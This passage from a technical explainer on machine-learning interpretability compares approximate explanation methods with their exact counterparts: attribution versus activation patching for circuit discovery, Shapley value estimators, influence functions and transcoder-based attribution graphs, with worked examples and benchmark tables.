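| Patch | Exact effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
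| Switch off A, with B on | 0 | 0 |
| Switch off B, with A on | 0 | 0 |
| Switch off both | −1 | 0 |
| Switch on A, with B off | +1 | +1 |
| Switch on B, with A off | +1 | +1 |
| Switch on both | +1 | +2 |

The estimate equals the exact effect for every patch of a single component, because the metric is linear in each of *a* and *b* when the other is fixed. A comparison of the two methods would find no errors. But a researcher who ranked components by the effect of switching them off would leave out both A and B, and the resulting circuit would fail.

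Patching in both directions reveals this case, since each component alone restores the behaviour. It helps less with a backup that becomes active only when the main component fails. To find such a backup directly, the researcher has to patch both components together. Testing every pair of heads is manageable in GPT-2 small, whose 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, but the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776. On larger models, it makes sense to test only pairs that include a head already known to matter.

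Joint effects can also be larger than the sum of the individual ones. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers at once on factual prompts. The peak effect was respectively 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as large as when they restored the same layers one at a time and added up the effects. Rather than being redundant, these layers seem to depend on one another, as when a behaviour requires both A and B.

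### Do the selected components reproduce the behaviour?

To test a whole circuit, researchers corrupt everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives:

faithfulness = (circuit's metric − corrupted metric) / (clean metric − corrupted metric)

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the full model does on corrupted inputs.

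Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, ran this test on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They scored the model's 32,491 connections with activation patching, attribution patching, and a new method, EAP-IG (the shared-path version of integrated gradients described earlier). They then built circuits of different sizes from each set of scores.

Exact scores didn't always give the best circuit. They did on the indirect-object task, where the activation-patching circuit quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6. But on a task that asks for a word's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, EAP-IG with KL divergence as its metric reached full faithfulness at 2,000 connections, and neither circuit built from exact scores did. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may perform well because it leaves out heads that work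 against the right answer.

On subject–verb agreement, attribution patching produced circuits with zero faithfulness until they contained 1,000 connections. Unlike the other methods, it didn't give a high score to the connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, which is essential on this task. Many of the heads it selected also had no incoming connection in the circuit, so they received only corrupted input. After Hanna and colleagues removed such heads, the circuits with 100 and 200 connections were empty.

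A circuit can contain most of the right parts and still not work. Hanna and colleagues checked how well overlap predicts faithfulness by running each task's circuit on the other tasks. The correlation was 0.86, but this came largely from pairs of circuits with very high or very low overlap. The circuits for word categories and for naming a capital's country had a moderate overlap of 0.58 (components in both circuits divided by components in either). The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task, a difference that overlap can't predict because it is the same in both directions.

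### Exact scores can give worse circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares circuit-finding methods on more models. It measures each method's faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and averages its distance from 1 over that range. The team could run activation patching on every connection only in the smaller models.

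| Model and task | Random scores | Activation patching | Attribution patching | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

*Average distance from full faithfulness. Lower is better.*

In Qwen, the exact scores from activation patching gave much worse circuits than either approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Activation patching was so slow that they used fewer examples for it, and it scores each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. The second reason can't explain the whole gap, because attribution patching also scores each connection separately and did far better. The results show how well each method worked in practice, but not which would work best with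 the same examples.

Another test used a small model trained to contain a known circuit. The AUC, the chance that a real connection scores higher than one outside the circuit, was 0.28 for activation patching and 0.73 for attribution patching. Having too few examples would normally pull the AUC towards 0.5, so the 0.28 probably also reflects a systematic error.

The average also gives little weight to small circuits, which are the ones people can hope to understand. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.6 at every size up to 5% of the connections, and were perfect above that, would score 0.02, as good as the best result for GPT-2 small. This may be why Hanna and colleagues, who looked for circuits with 1% to 2% of the connections, found a clear gap between exact and estimated scores on the indirect-object task, while Mueller and colleagues found almost none.

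### When does a less accurate score find a better circuit?

A score can be wrong about individual effects because it contains information about joint ones. In the example where A or B is enough, EAP-IG gives each component a score of −0.5, half the effect of switching off both, just as the shared path split the joint effect in the earlier example of two multiplied activations. Both scores are wrong for the individual components, but they put A and B above components that do nothing, and a circuit that keeps either one will work. The exact scores of zero would discard both. (GIM, with its large per-head errors, may suit circuit-finding for a similar reason.)

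Hanna and colleagues' measurements fit this account, although they don't prove it. EAP-IG's total error against the exact effects wasn't consistently lower than attribution patching's, and its full ranking was further from the exact one. Yet its circuits were at least as faithful on every task, and it agreed better with activation patching on which connections belonged in the top 50 or so. Errors lower in the ranking rarely change which connections a small circuit includes, which is also how Syed and colleagues could find both a weak correlation and good circuit recovery.

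An approximation can also be the better choice if it covers more prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effects of GPT-2 small's connections one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For attribution patching estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

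Suppose the standard deviation across prompts is 0.5 times the mean for exact effects and 1.2 times the mean for estimates. Averaging exact effects over 10 prompts gives a standard error of 16% of the mean and takes about 325,000 forward passes to patch every connection. Averaging estimates over 500 prompts gives a standard error of 5% and takes the equivalent of about 2,000 forward passes. If the approximation shrinks all the effects by a similar proportion, the estimates give the more reliable ranking. But if it misses a connection on every prompt, averaging over more prompts won't correct the error.

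In the plots from Méloux and colleagues, attribution patching's estimates generally had a lower standard deviation than the exact effects. The ratio of standard deviation to mean still rose, because the mean was lower by a larger proportion. They conclude that attribution patching adds noise to effects that already vary, but an approximation that underestimates the average effect could produce this pattern without adding noise.

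### Would other prompts give the same circuit?

A method can find a faithful circuit on one set of prompts and a quite different circuit on another. Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times, ran EAP-IG on each sample, and compared the circuits by Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks, which means that two circuits of equal size would share 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest a minimum average of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, or 89% of connections shared for circuits of equal size.

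Changing the method has a larger effect than changing the prompts. On Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven combinations of scoring method, averaging method and type of patch each produced a circuit. Six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts. The smallest of these six had 10 connections and the largest had 28, and their sizes and Jaccard index imply that they shared only three. So faithfulness alone doesn't single out one circuit.

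Not all of these instabilities come from the approximation, since exact effects also vary between prompts. But Méloux and colleagues didn't repeat the resampling with circuits built from exact scores, so it is unclear how much more stable those would be. Removing components with unstable effects seems to help. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), this and combining several methods were particularly effective in a 2025 competition based on the same benchmark.

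Stability doesn't show that an explanation is right either, because a circuit that appears on every prompt may also appear on every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests this on six tasks in five models. Each task's circuit consists of the components that score in the top 10% on at least half of the task's prompts.

| EAP-IG circuits made of | Share of one prompt's top components in the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit rather than another's |
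|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

*The shares are medians over models and tasks.*

Circuits of heads and layers were consistent across prompts, but removing another task's circuit damaged performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP layers that the model may need for almost any text. Neuron circuits, by contrast, were specific to their task, but the neurons that mattered changed from one prompt to the next.

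The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. For heads and layers, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Both methods are approximations, so without exact scores it is hard to tell whether the models lack consistent, task-specific circuits or the methods fail to find them.

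### Why exact patching is still the right target

Activation patching can miss redundant components and lead to poor circuits, so an estimate that differs from its exact effects could be an improvement. Agreement between the two might therefore seem unimportant.

Attribution patching has no separate definition of importance. Its scores are meaningful because they approximate the effect of actually patching each component. If a head's estimate is −0.5 and its exact effect is zero, the approximation is wrong, even if including the head improves the circuit or the exact effect is a poor measure of importance.

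A score that is useful because it reflects joint effects should be compared with an experiment that changes the components together. Kramár and colleagues define the exact effect of a set of components as the change measured when all of them are patched, just as they do for a single component. In the example where either A or B is enough, EAP-IG's scores add up to −1, the exact effect of switching off both. That agreement supports using the scores to describe the pair, but not to describe A or B alone.

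Exact effects also help you find out why a circuit fails. Hanna and colleagues included activation-patching circuits in their comparison because these have no approximation error. On the indirect-object task, those circuits were clearly more faithful than the gradient-based ones, so more accurate estimates should help. On the word-category task, even exact scores didn't give a fully faithful circuit. Better estimates of individual effects wouldn't fix that, so the next step would be to measure components together or change how you build the circuit from the scores.

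## Do other approximate explanations match their exact versions?

Attribution patching is one of several explanation methods that estimate a quantity too slow to compute exactly. Shapley values divide a model's output among its input features. Influence functions estimate how each training example affected the model. Attribution graphs trace one answer through a simplified substitute for the network.

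Some of the error in these methods is sampling error, which comes from using only some of the possible cases and shrinks as the method uses more. The rest is assumption error, which comes from computing something different from the quantity the researcher wants, so more computation doesn't remove it. The error from curvature in attribution patching is assumption error, since rerunning the method gives the same wrong number.

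### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory. Suppose players join a game one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the payoff when it joins. A player's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of joining.

Suppose a game pays 1 when A is present with B or C, and 0 otherwise.

| Order of joining | Player who raises the payoff to 1 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
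| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A gets the credit in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so the exact values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. To explain a prediction, a researcher treats the input features as players and the model's output as the payoff. The exact calculation needs the payoff of every subset of players, which means 8 payoffs for three players and over a million for 20.

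The simplest approximation is to average over a random sample of orders. A's credit in one order is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 2/9. The standard error is √(0.222/100), or about 0.05, with 100 orders and about 0.005 with 10,000.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, samples subsets instead of orders. It looks for one score per player such that the scores in each subset add up to something close to that subset's payoff, while all the scores together add up to the full payoff. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025), which uses the method to divide responsibility for carbon emissions, gives the weight of a subset with *s* of the *n* players as

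weight ∝ (*n* − 1) / [*C*(*n*, *s*) · *s* · (*n* − *s*)]

where *C*(*n*, *s*) is the number of subsets of that size. In the three-player game, every subset of one or two players has the same weight. If B and C each score *y*, then A scores 1 − 2*y*, and the squared errors add up to 12*y*² − 4*y* + 1. This is smallest at *y* = 1/6, so KernelSHAP gives the exact Shapley values when it uses every subset.

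With few subsets, KernelSHAP's estimate can be badly wrong. If the sample contains only A alone and B alone, both payoffs are 0, so the best fit assigns 0 to A and B and the whole payoff to C. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on sampling methods, points out that if the payoff is a sum of separate contributions, the estimate is exact as soon as the sample is large enough to give a unique answer. The sampling error therefore comes from interactions between players.

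TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values for decision trees and models that combine many trees. It uses the structure of the trees instead of sampling, so the values are exact, but only for a particular definition of the payoff.

### What does it mean for a feature to be missing?

A model needs a value for every feature, so the payoff of a subset depends on how the researcher fills in the features outside it. Under the marginal definition, the researcher draws the missing values from the data without regard to the known ones. Under the conditional definition, the researcher draws only values that occur together with the known ones. The two definitions agree if the features are independent.

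Suppose two yes-or-no features always match and are "yes" half the time. The model outputs 1 if the first is "yes" and 0 otherwise, ignoring the second. When both are "yes", the output is 0.5 above its average.

| Payoff definition | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |

KernelSHAP usually fills in missing features as if they were independent, so here it gives 0.5 and 0. Both scores differ from the conditional values by 0.25, even when KernelSHAP uses every subset. Filling in features independently also tests the model on inputs that never occur, in this case a "yes" paired with a "no".

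The better definition depends on the question. The marginal values correctly show that the model ignores the second feature, while the conditional values show that both features are equally informative about the output.

The marginal version of TreeSHAP fills in missing features from a set of background examples. The original version follows both branches wherever the tree splits on a missing feature, and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. Its attributions can therefore differ between two trees that produce the same output for every input. In one such pair, the first tree splits only on the first feature, and the original version attributes 0.5 to that feature and 0 to the second. The other tree splits on the second feature and then on the first, and each feature gets 0.25. TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for both trees, but the value function it uses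 depends on the shape of the tree.

### Comparisons with full enumeration

The standard way to test a Shapley estimator is to compare it with exact values, calculated from the payoff of every subset, on a problem small enough to allow it. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) did this for models that predict by averaging similar training examples, with the training examples as players. On 12,000 random problems, its fast algorithms matched full enumeration to within rounding error. These algorithms are exact because they use the simple structure of nearest-neighbour models, which neural networks lack.

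For neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) introduces VeriSHAP, which calculates exact marginal values or upper and lower bounds on them. Of the data sets with exact values available, the paper uses the three with the most features to test two sampling methods, KernelSHAP and TreeMSR. Both ran out of memory before they could match VeriSHAP's accuracy. KernelSHAP took 123 to 351 seconds with the largest samples that fit in memory. The remaining error comes from sampling, so more memory would reduce it by allowing larger samples, but it can still matter at the limits of ordinary hardware.

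A fair comparison requires every method to use the same payoff definition, model and inputs, as in the tests in *QuadraSHAP* (2026). For models too large for a reference calculation, *QuadraSHAP* checks whether the values add up to the right total. Exact values always pass this check, so a failure means there is an error. But KernelSHAP forces its values to add up to the right total, so they pass even when individual values are wrong.

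### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's loss on a test example would change if the model had trained without one of its training examples. The exact alternative is to remove that example and retrain. With *n* training examples, the estimate is

change in test loss ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*ℓ*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*(removed)

Here ∇*ℓ* is the gradient of the loss on one example with respect to the model's weights, and *H* is the Hessian of the average training loss. Multiplying *H*⁻¹ by the removed example's gradient estimates how removing it would change the weights, and the test example's gradient converts that into a change in test loss. Like attribution patching, this is a first-order Taylor expansion, but the variable is how much a training example counts in the training loss.

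For example, suppose a model has one parameter, the average of the four numbers 0, 0, 0 and 4, so it equals 1. Training minimises half the squared distance to each number, so *H* is 1 and the gradient for the last number is 1 − 4 = −3. The estimated change in the parameter from removing that number is −3/4. The exact change is −1, because the other three numbers average 0. For this model with *n* numbers, the estimate is always (*n* − 1)/*n* of the exact change, so the error with 1,000 numbers is 0.1%.

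The formula assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Neural networks violate this assumption, and *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that the estimates were often poor. For the test image with the highest loss on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.95 in a network with 2,600 parameters but 0.24 in ResNet-50, a much deeper network. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images in the study.

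The rank correlation also depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In a small network trained on measurements of iris flowers, it fell from 0.97 to 0.51 without weight decay. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, some deep networks had higher correlations without weight decay. ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.72 without it and 0.64 with it, again for the test image with the highest loss.

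The measured effects were themselves unreliable on ImageNet. Basu and colleagues retrained each model for two more epochs from its trained weights. When they did the same without removing any image, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Such a change could easily hide the effect of one image among 1.2 million. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined these experiments, covering both the method and the validation procedures.

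### A different exact quantity

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that influence functions are a good approximation to something other than retraining. They divide the disagreement into five parts. Three come from a difference between the two questions:

- Retraining usually starts from random weights, but the formula describes a small move from the trained weights.
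- Researchers add a constant, called damping, to make *H* invertible. This has the same effect as a penalty for moving far from the trained weights.
- Training usually stops before the loss reaches its lowest point, so further training would change the weights even with no example removed.

The other two are approximation errors, one from the Taylor expansion and one from calculating *H*⁻¹∇*ℓ* only roughly. In most of the networks tested, these errors were at least ten times smaller than the differences between the questions.

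Bae and colleagues then defined the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), an experiment that matches the formula better. It starts with the trained model and adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the removed example, while penalising changes to the weights and to the model's outputs on the training data. They removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the estimated change in test loss with three exact versions.

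| Network (MNIST) | Retrained from initial weights | Retrained from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

*Pearson correlation with the influence estimates.*

With 20 examples, unrelated numbers often have a correlation as high as 0.4, so most of the retraining results are consistent with no relationship. The agreement with the PBRF is far too strong to be chance, but it is weaker for ranks. LeNet's Spearman correlation with the PBRF is 0.52, so a few large effects probably account for much of its Pearson correlation of 0.93.

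This agreement is partly by design, because the PBRF's definition includes the same damping and starting point as the formula. The comparison is still a real test, because one can compute the PBRF by ordinary training, without the formula, and the Taylor expansion could have been inaccurate.

Later work adopted the PBRF as the target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it to justify applying influence functions to large language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) measures errors for groups of examples against the PBRF instead of retraining. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence for the PBRF, which is true of the slope at the starting point. For removing a whole example, the formula is still a straight-line estimate, and Bae and colleagues found that its error rises sharply as more examples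 are removed.

Whether the PBRF is the right target depends on the question. Bae and colleagues show that the PBRF can be used to find mislabelled training examples. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model would have learned a fact without a certain document can only test this directly by retraining the model without it.

### The linear datamodeling score

The usual test against retraining is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS:

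1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on a test example.
3. Predict each loss by adding up the scores of the training examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses, and average it over test examples.

Removing many training examples at once has a larger effect than removing one, so the effect is easier to detect. But the initial weights and the order of the data vary randomly between training runs, so two models trained on the same subset have different losses, and no score for the training data can predict that difference.

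Like rounding noise in activation patching, this variation limits the correlation that even a perfect method can achieve. Let *S* be the variance in average loss between subsets, *N* the variance between runs on the same subset, and *R* the number of runs per subset. The highest possible Pearson correlation is then

√(*S* / (*S* + *N*/*R*))

If the noise variance is four times the variance between subsets, the limit is 0.45 with one run per subset, 0.85 with ten and 0.98 with a hundred. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), a study of how the approximation of *H* affects influence functions, trains several models per subset for this reason.

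*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) corrects for the noise instead. Independent noise raises the variance of the measured losses but doesn't change their average covariance with the predictions, so the paper can remove its effect on the Pearson correlation. If the measured correlation is 0.30 and the limit set by noise is 0.45, the corrected value is 0.30/0.45, or 0.67. The paper then converts the corrected value to a Spearman correlation by assuming that the predictions and losses are jointly normal.

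A low LDS therefore doesn't always mean that the scores are poor, and scores with a high LDS may still not describe the data completely. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that different relationships between subsets and outcomes can have identical scores. For example, the game above has Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 for A, B and C. A game where A always adds 2/3, and B and C always add 1/6 each, has the same values. But A alone is worth 0 in the first game and 2/3 in the second.

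### Exact derivatives through training

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed both the training noise and the approximation of the gradient. They fixed the initial weights and data order, so the same training set always gives the same model. They then calculated the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to each training example's weight by working backwards through every training step. This doesn't require *H*⁻¹ or the assumption that training has converged.

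They compared the result with two earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC. After they removed a random 1% of the training data from a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for the earlier methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, it was 0.97 for MAGIC, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, but those from TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude. Errors in size don't lower the LDS because it uses only ranks.

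The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in accuracy. TRAK and EK-FAC are meant to predict the average result over many random training runs, but Ilyas and Engstrom tested them on one fixed run. Even a perfect prediction of the average would miss effects specific to that run.

MAGIC's derivative is exact, but its prediction for a smaller training set is still a linear estimate. Its LDS falls as the share of removed data rises from 1% to 20%, as expected from curvature. Scores from tests with different subset sizes are therefore hard to compare. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) tests its estimates on GPT-2 with 100 subsets that each leave out half the training data, a much larger share than in MAGIC's tests.

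As with the correlations for attribution patching, an LDS of 0.96 doesn't rule out that the method missed an influential training example. If the examples' effects add up, missing one that contributes 8% of the sum of squared effects lowers the Pearson correlation from 1 to 0.96. In CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that example's effect would be about 63 times the typical size. Finding such errors would require retraining without individual examples.

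The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in an example's weight don't make the derivative jump. Many standard training procedures have to be changed to meet this condition. Each test example takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model, so 10,000 test examples take the compute of 30,000 to 50,000 training runs. Retraining once without each of the 50,000 images takes 50,000 runs and gives exact effects on every test example.

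### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's circuit tracing avoids the straight-line approximation by building a substitute model in which the effects of one part on another are linear. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates a language model's MLP layers with sparse features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

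For each prompt, they also fix the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values from the original run, and add a constant error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original MLP's. The direct effect of one feature on the input to another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, which a backward pass computes exactly. An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects, from the words of the prompt to the model's answer.

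The substitute always gives the same output as the original model on that prompt, even if the transcoder is poor. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. But they stay constant when a researcher changes a feature, while the real error might change. Suppose an MLP outputs 10, of which the features account for 7 and the error term for 3. Removing a feature that contributes 2 lowers the substitute's output to 8. If the real MLP's output falls only to 9, the predicted effect is twice the real one.

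Ameisen and colleagues also tested the transcoder without error terms and with attention free to change. In an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. The sample was demanding because it included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

### Do the graphs predict interventions?

The more direct test is to change a feature in the original model and compare the effects with those predicted by the graph. Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features. The Spearman correlation between the measured effects and the influence predicted by the graph was 0.72.

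That figure is based on absolute effects, because the predicted influence has no sign, so it can't reveal a feature that acts in the wrong direction. The researchers also kept attention fixed in the original model, and they note that under this condition the experiments are almost certain to confirm direct effects between features. The informative test is whether the graph also predicts effects that pass through other features.

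In a broader test, they made the same change in the substitute and the original model and compared how the activations responded. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the squared error was about 40% of the size of the original model's response. The disagreement grew with each layer, especially in the size of the response. Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately but did slightly worse on this test, so increasing their size doesn't seem to fix the disagreement.

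Many of the interventions in the paper's case studies support the main paths in the graphs. But to change the model's answer, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values instead of zero. They also usually changed groups of features at once and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. These experiments are therefore better evidence of which features matter than of how much each one matters.

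Fixing the attention weights causes an assumption error of its own. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because a head attends to the word after the first "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the prediction, but not why the head attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation makes the graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

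### Later tests of the substitute

Most of the later tests measure how much of a graph the features account for. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that passes through features rather than error terms. The completeness score measures the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error terms, so partly explained nodes get partial credit. If 10% of every node's input comes from error terms, completeness is 0.9, but only 59% of the influence along a five-step path traces back to the prompt. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

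*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows that a transcoder can become less accurate with little change in the completeness score. It edited a single fact in a language model but kept the transcoder trained on the unedited version. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 and the completeness score by only 0.06. On prompts about other facts, neither changed much. The transcoder no longer described how the model recalled the edited fact, but error terms accounted for what it missed.

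*DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 with transcoders, without error terms. Across 512 prompts, the images kept their overall composition and style but differed in fine details such as textures and small objects. Like the 50% figure for language models, this result shows how well the substitute reproduces normal outputs, not whether it responds to changes as the original model does.

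Testing the response requires interventions, which the open-source tool *circuit-tracer* supports on models that have transcoders. Changing enough features of any kind can alter an answer, so these tests need a control. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each chosen set of features with a random set that has the same number of features in each layer.

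### What counts as exact?

| Method | Exact quantity | Error that more computation reduces | Error that remains | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Average credit over all orders, for a chosen payoff | Too few orders or subsets | A payoff that doesn't fit the question | Full enumeration on small problems |
| Influence functions | Loss after retraining, or the PBRF | Noise in the retrained losses, rough calculation of *H*⁻¹∇*ℓ* | Curvature, and the difference between retraining and the PBRF | LDS |
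| Attribution graphs | Effect of changing a feature in the original model | Some of the transcoder's reconstruction error | Fixed attention and constant error terms | Interventions on the original model |

For Shapley values, "exact" means that the calculation is done in full, but two researchers' exact values can still differ if they treat missing features differently. For influence functions, the exact quantity is the result of an experiment, and it depends on whether the researcher averages over random runs, fixes one run or starts from the trained weights. Attribution graphs are exact only for the substitute model, so researchers need separate experiments to check how accurately the graphs explain the original model.

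Attribution patching most resembles influence functions, but its exact counterpart, activation patching, is much easier to measure. Activation patching involves no training, so training noise doesn't limit the correlation, and you can check an estimate without retraining a model.
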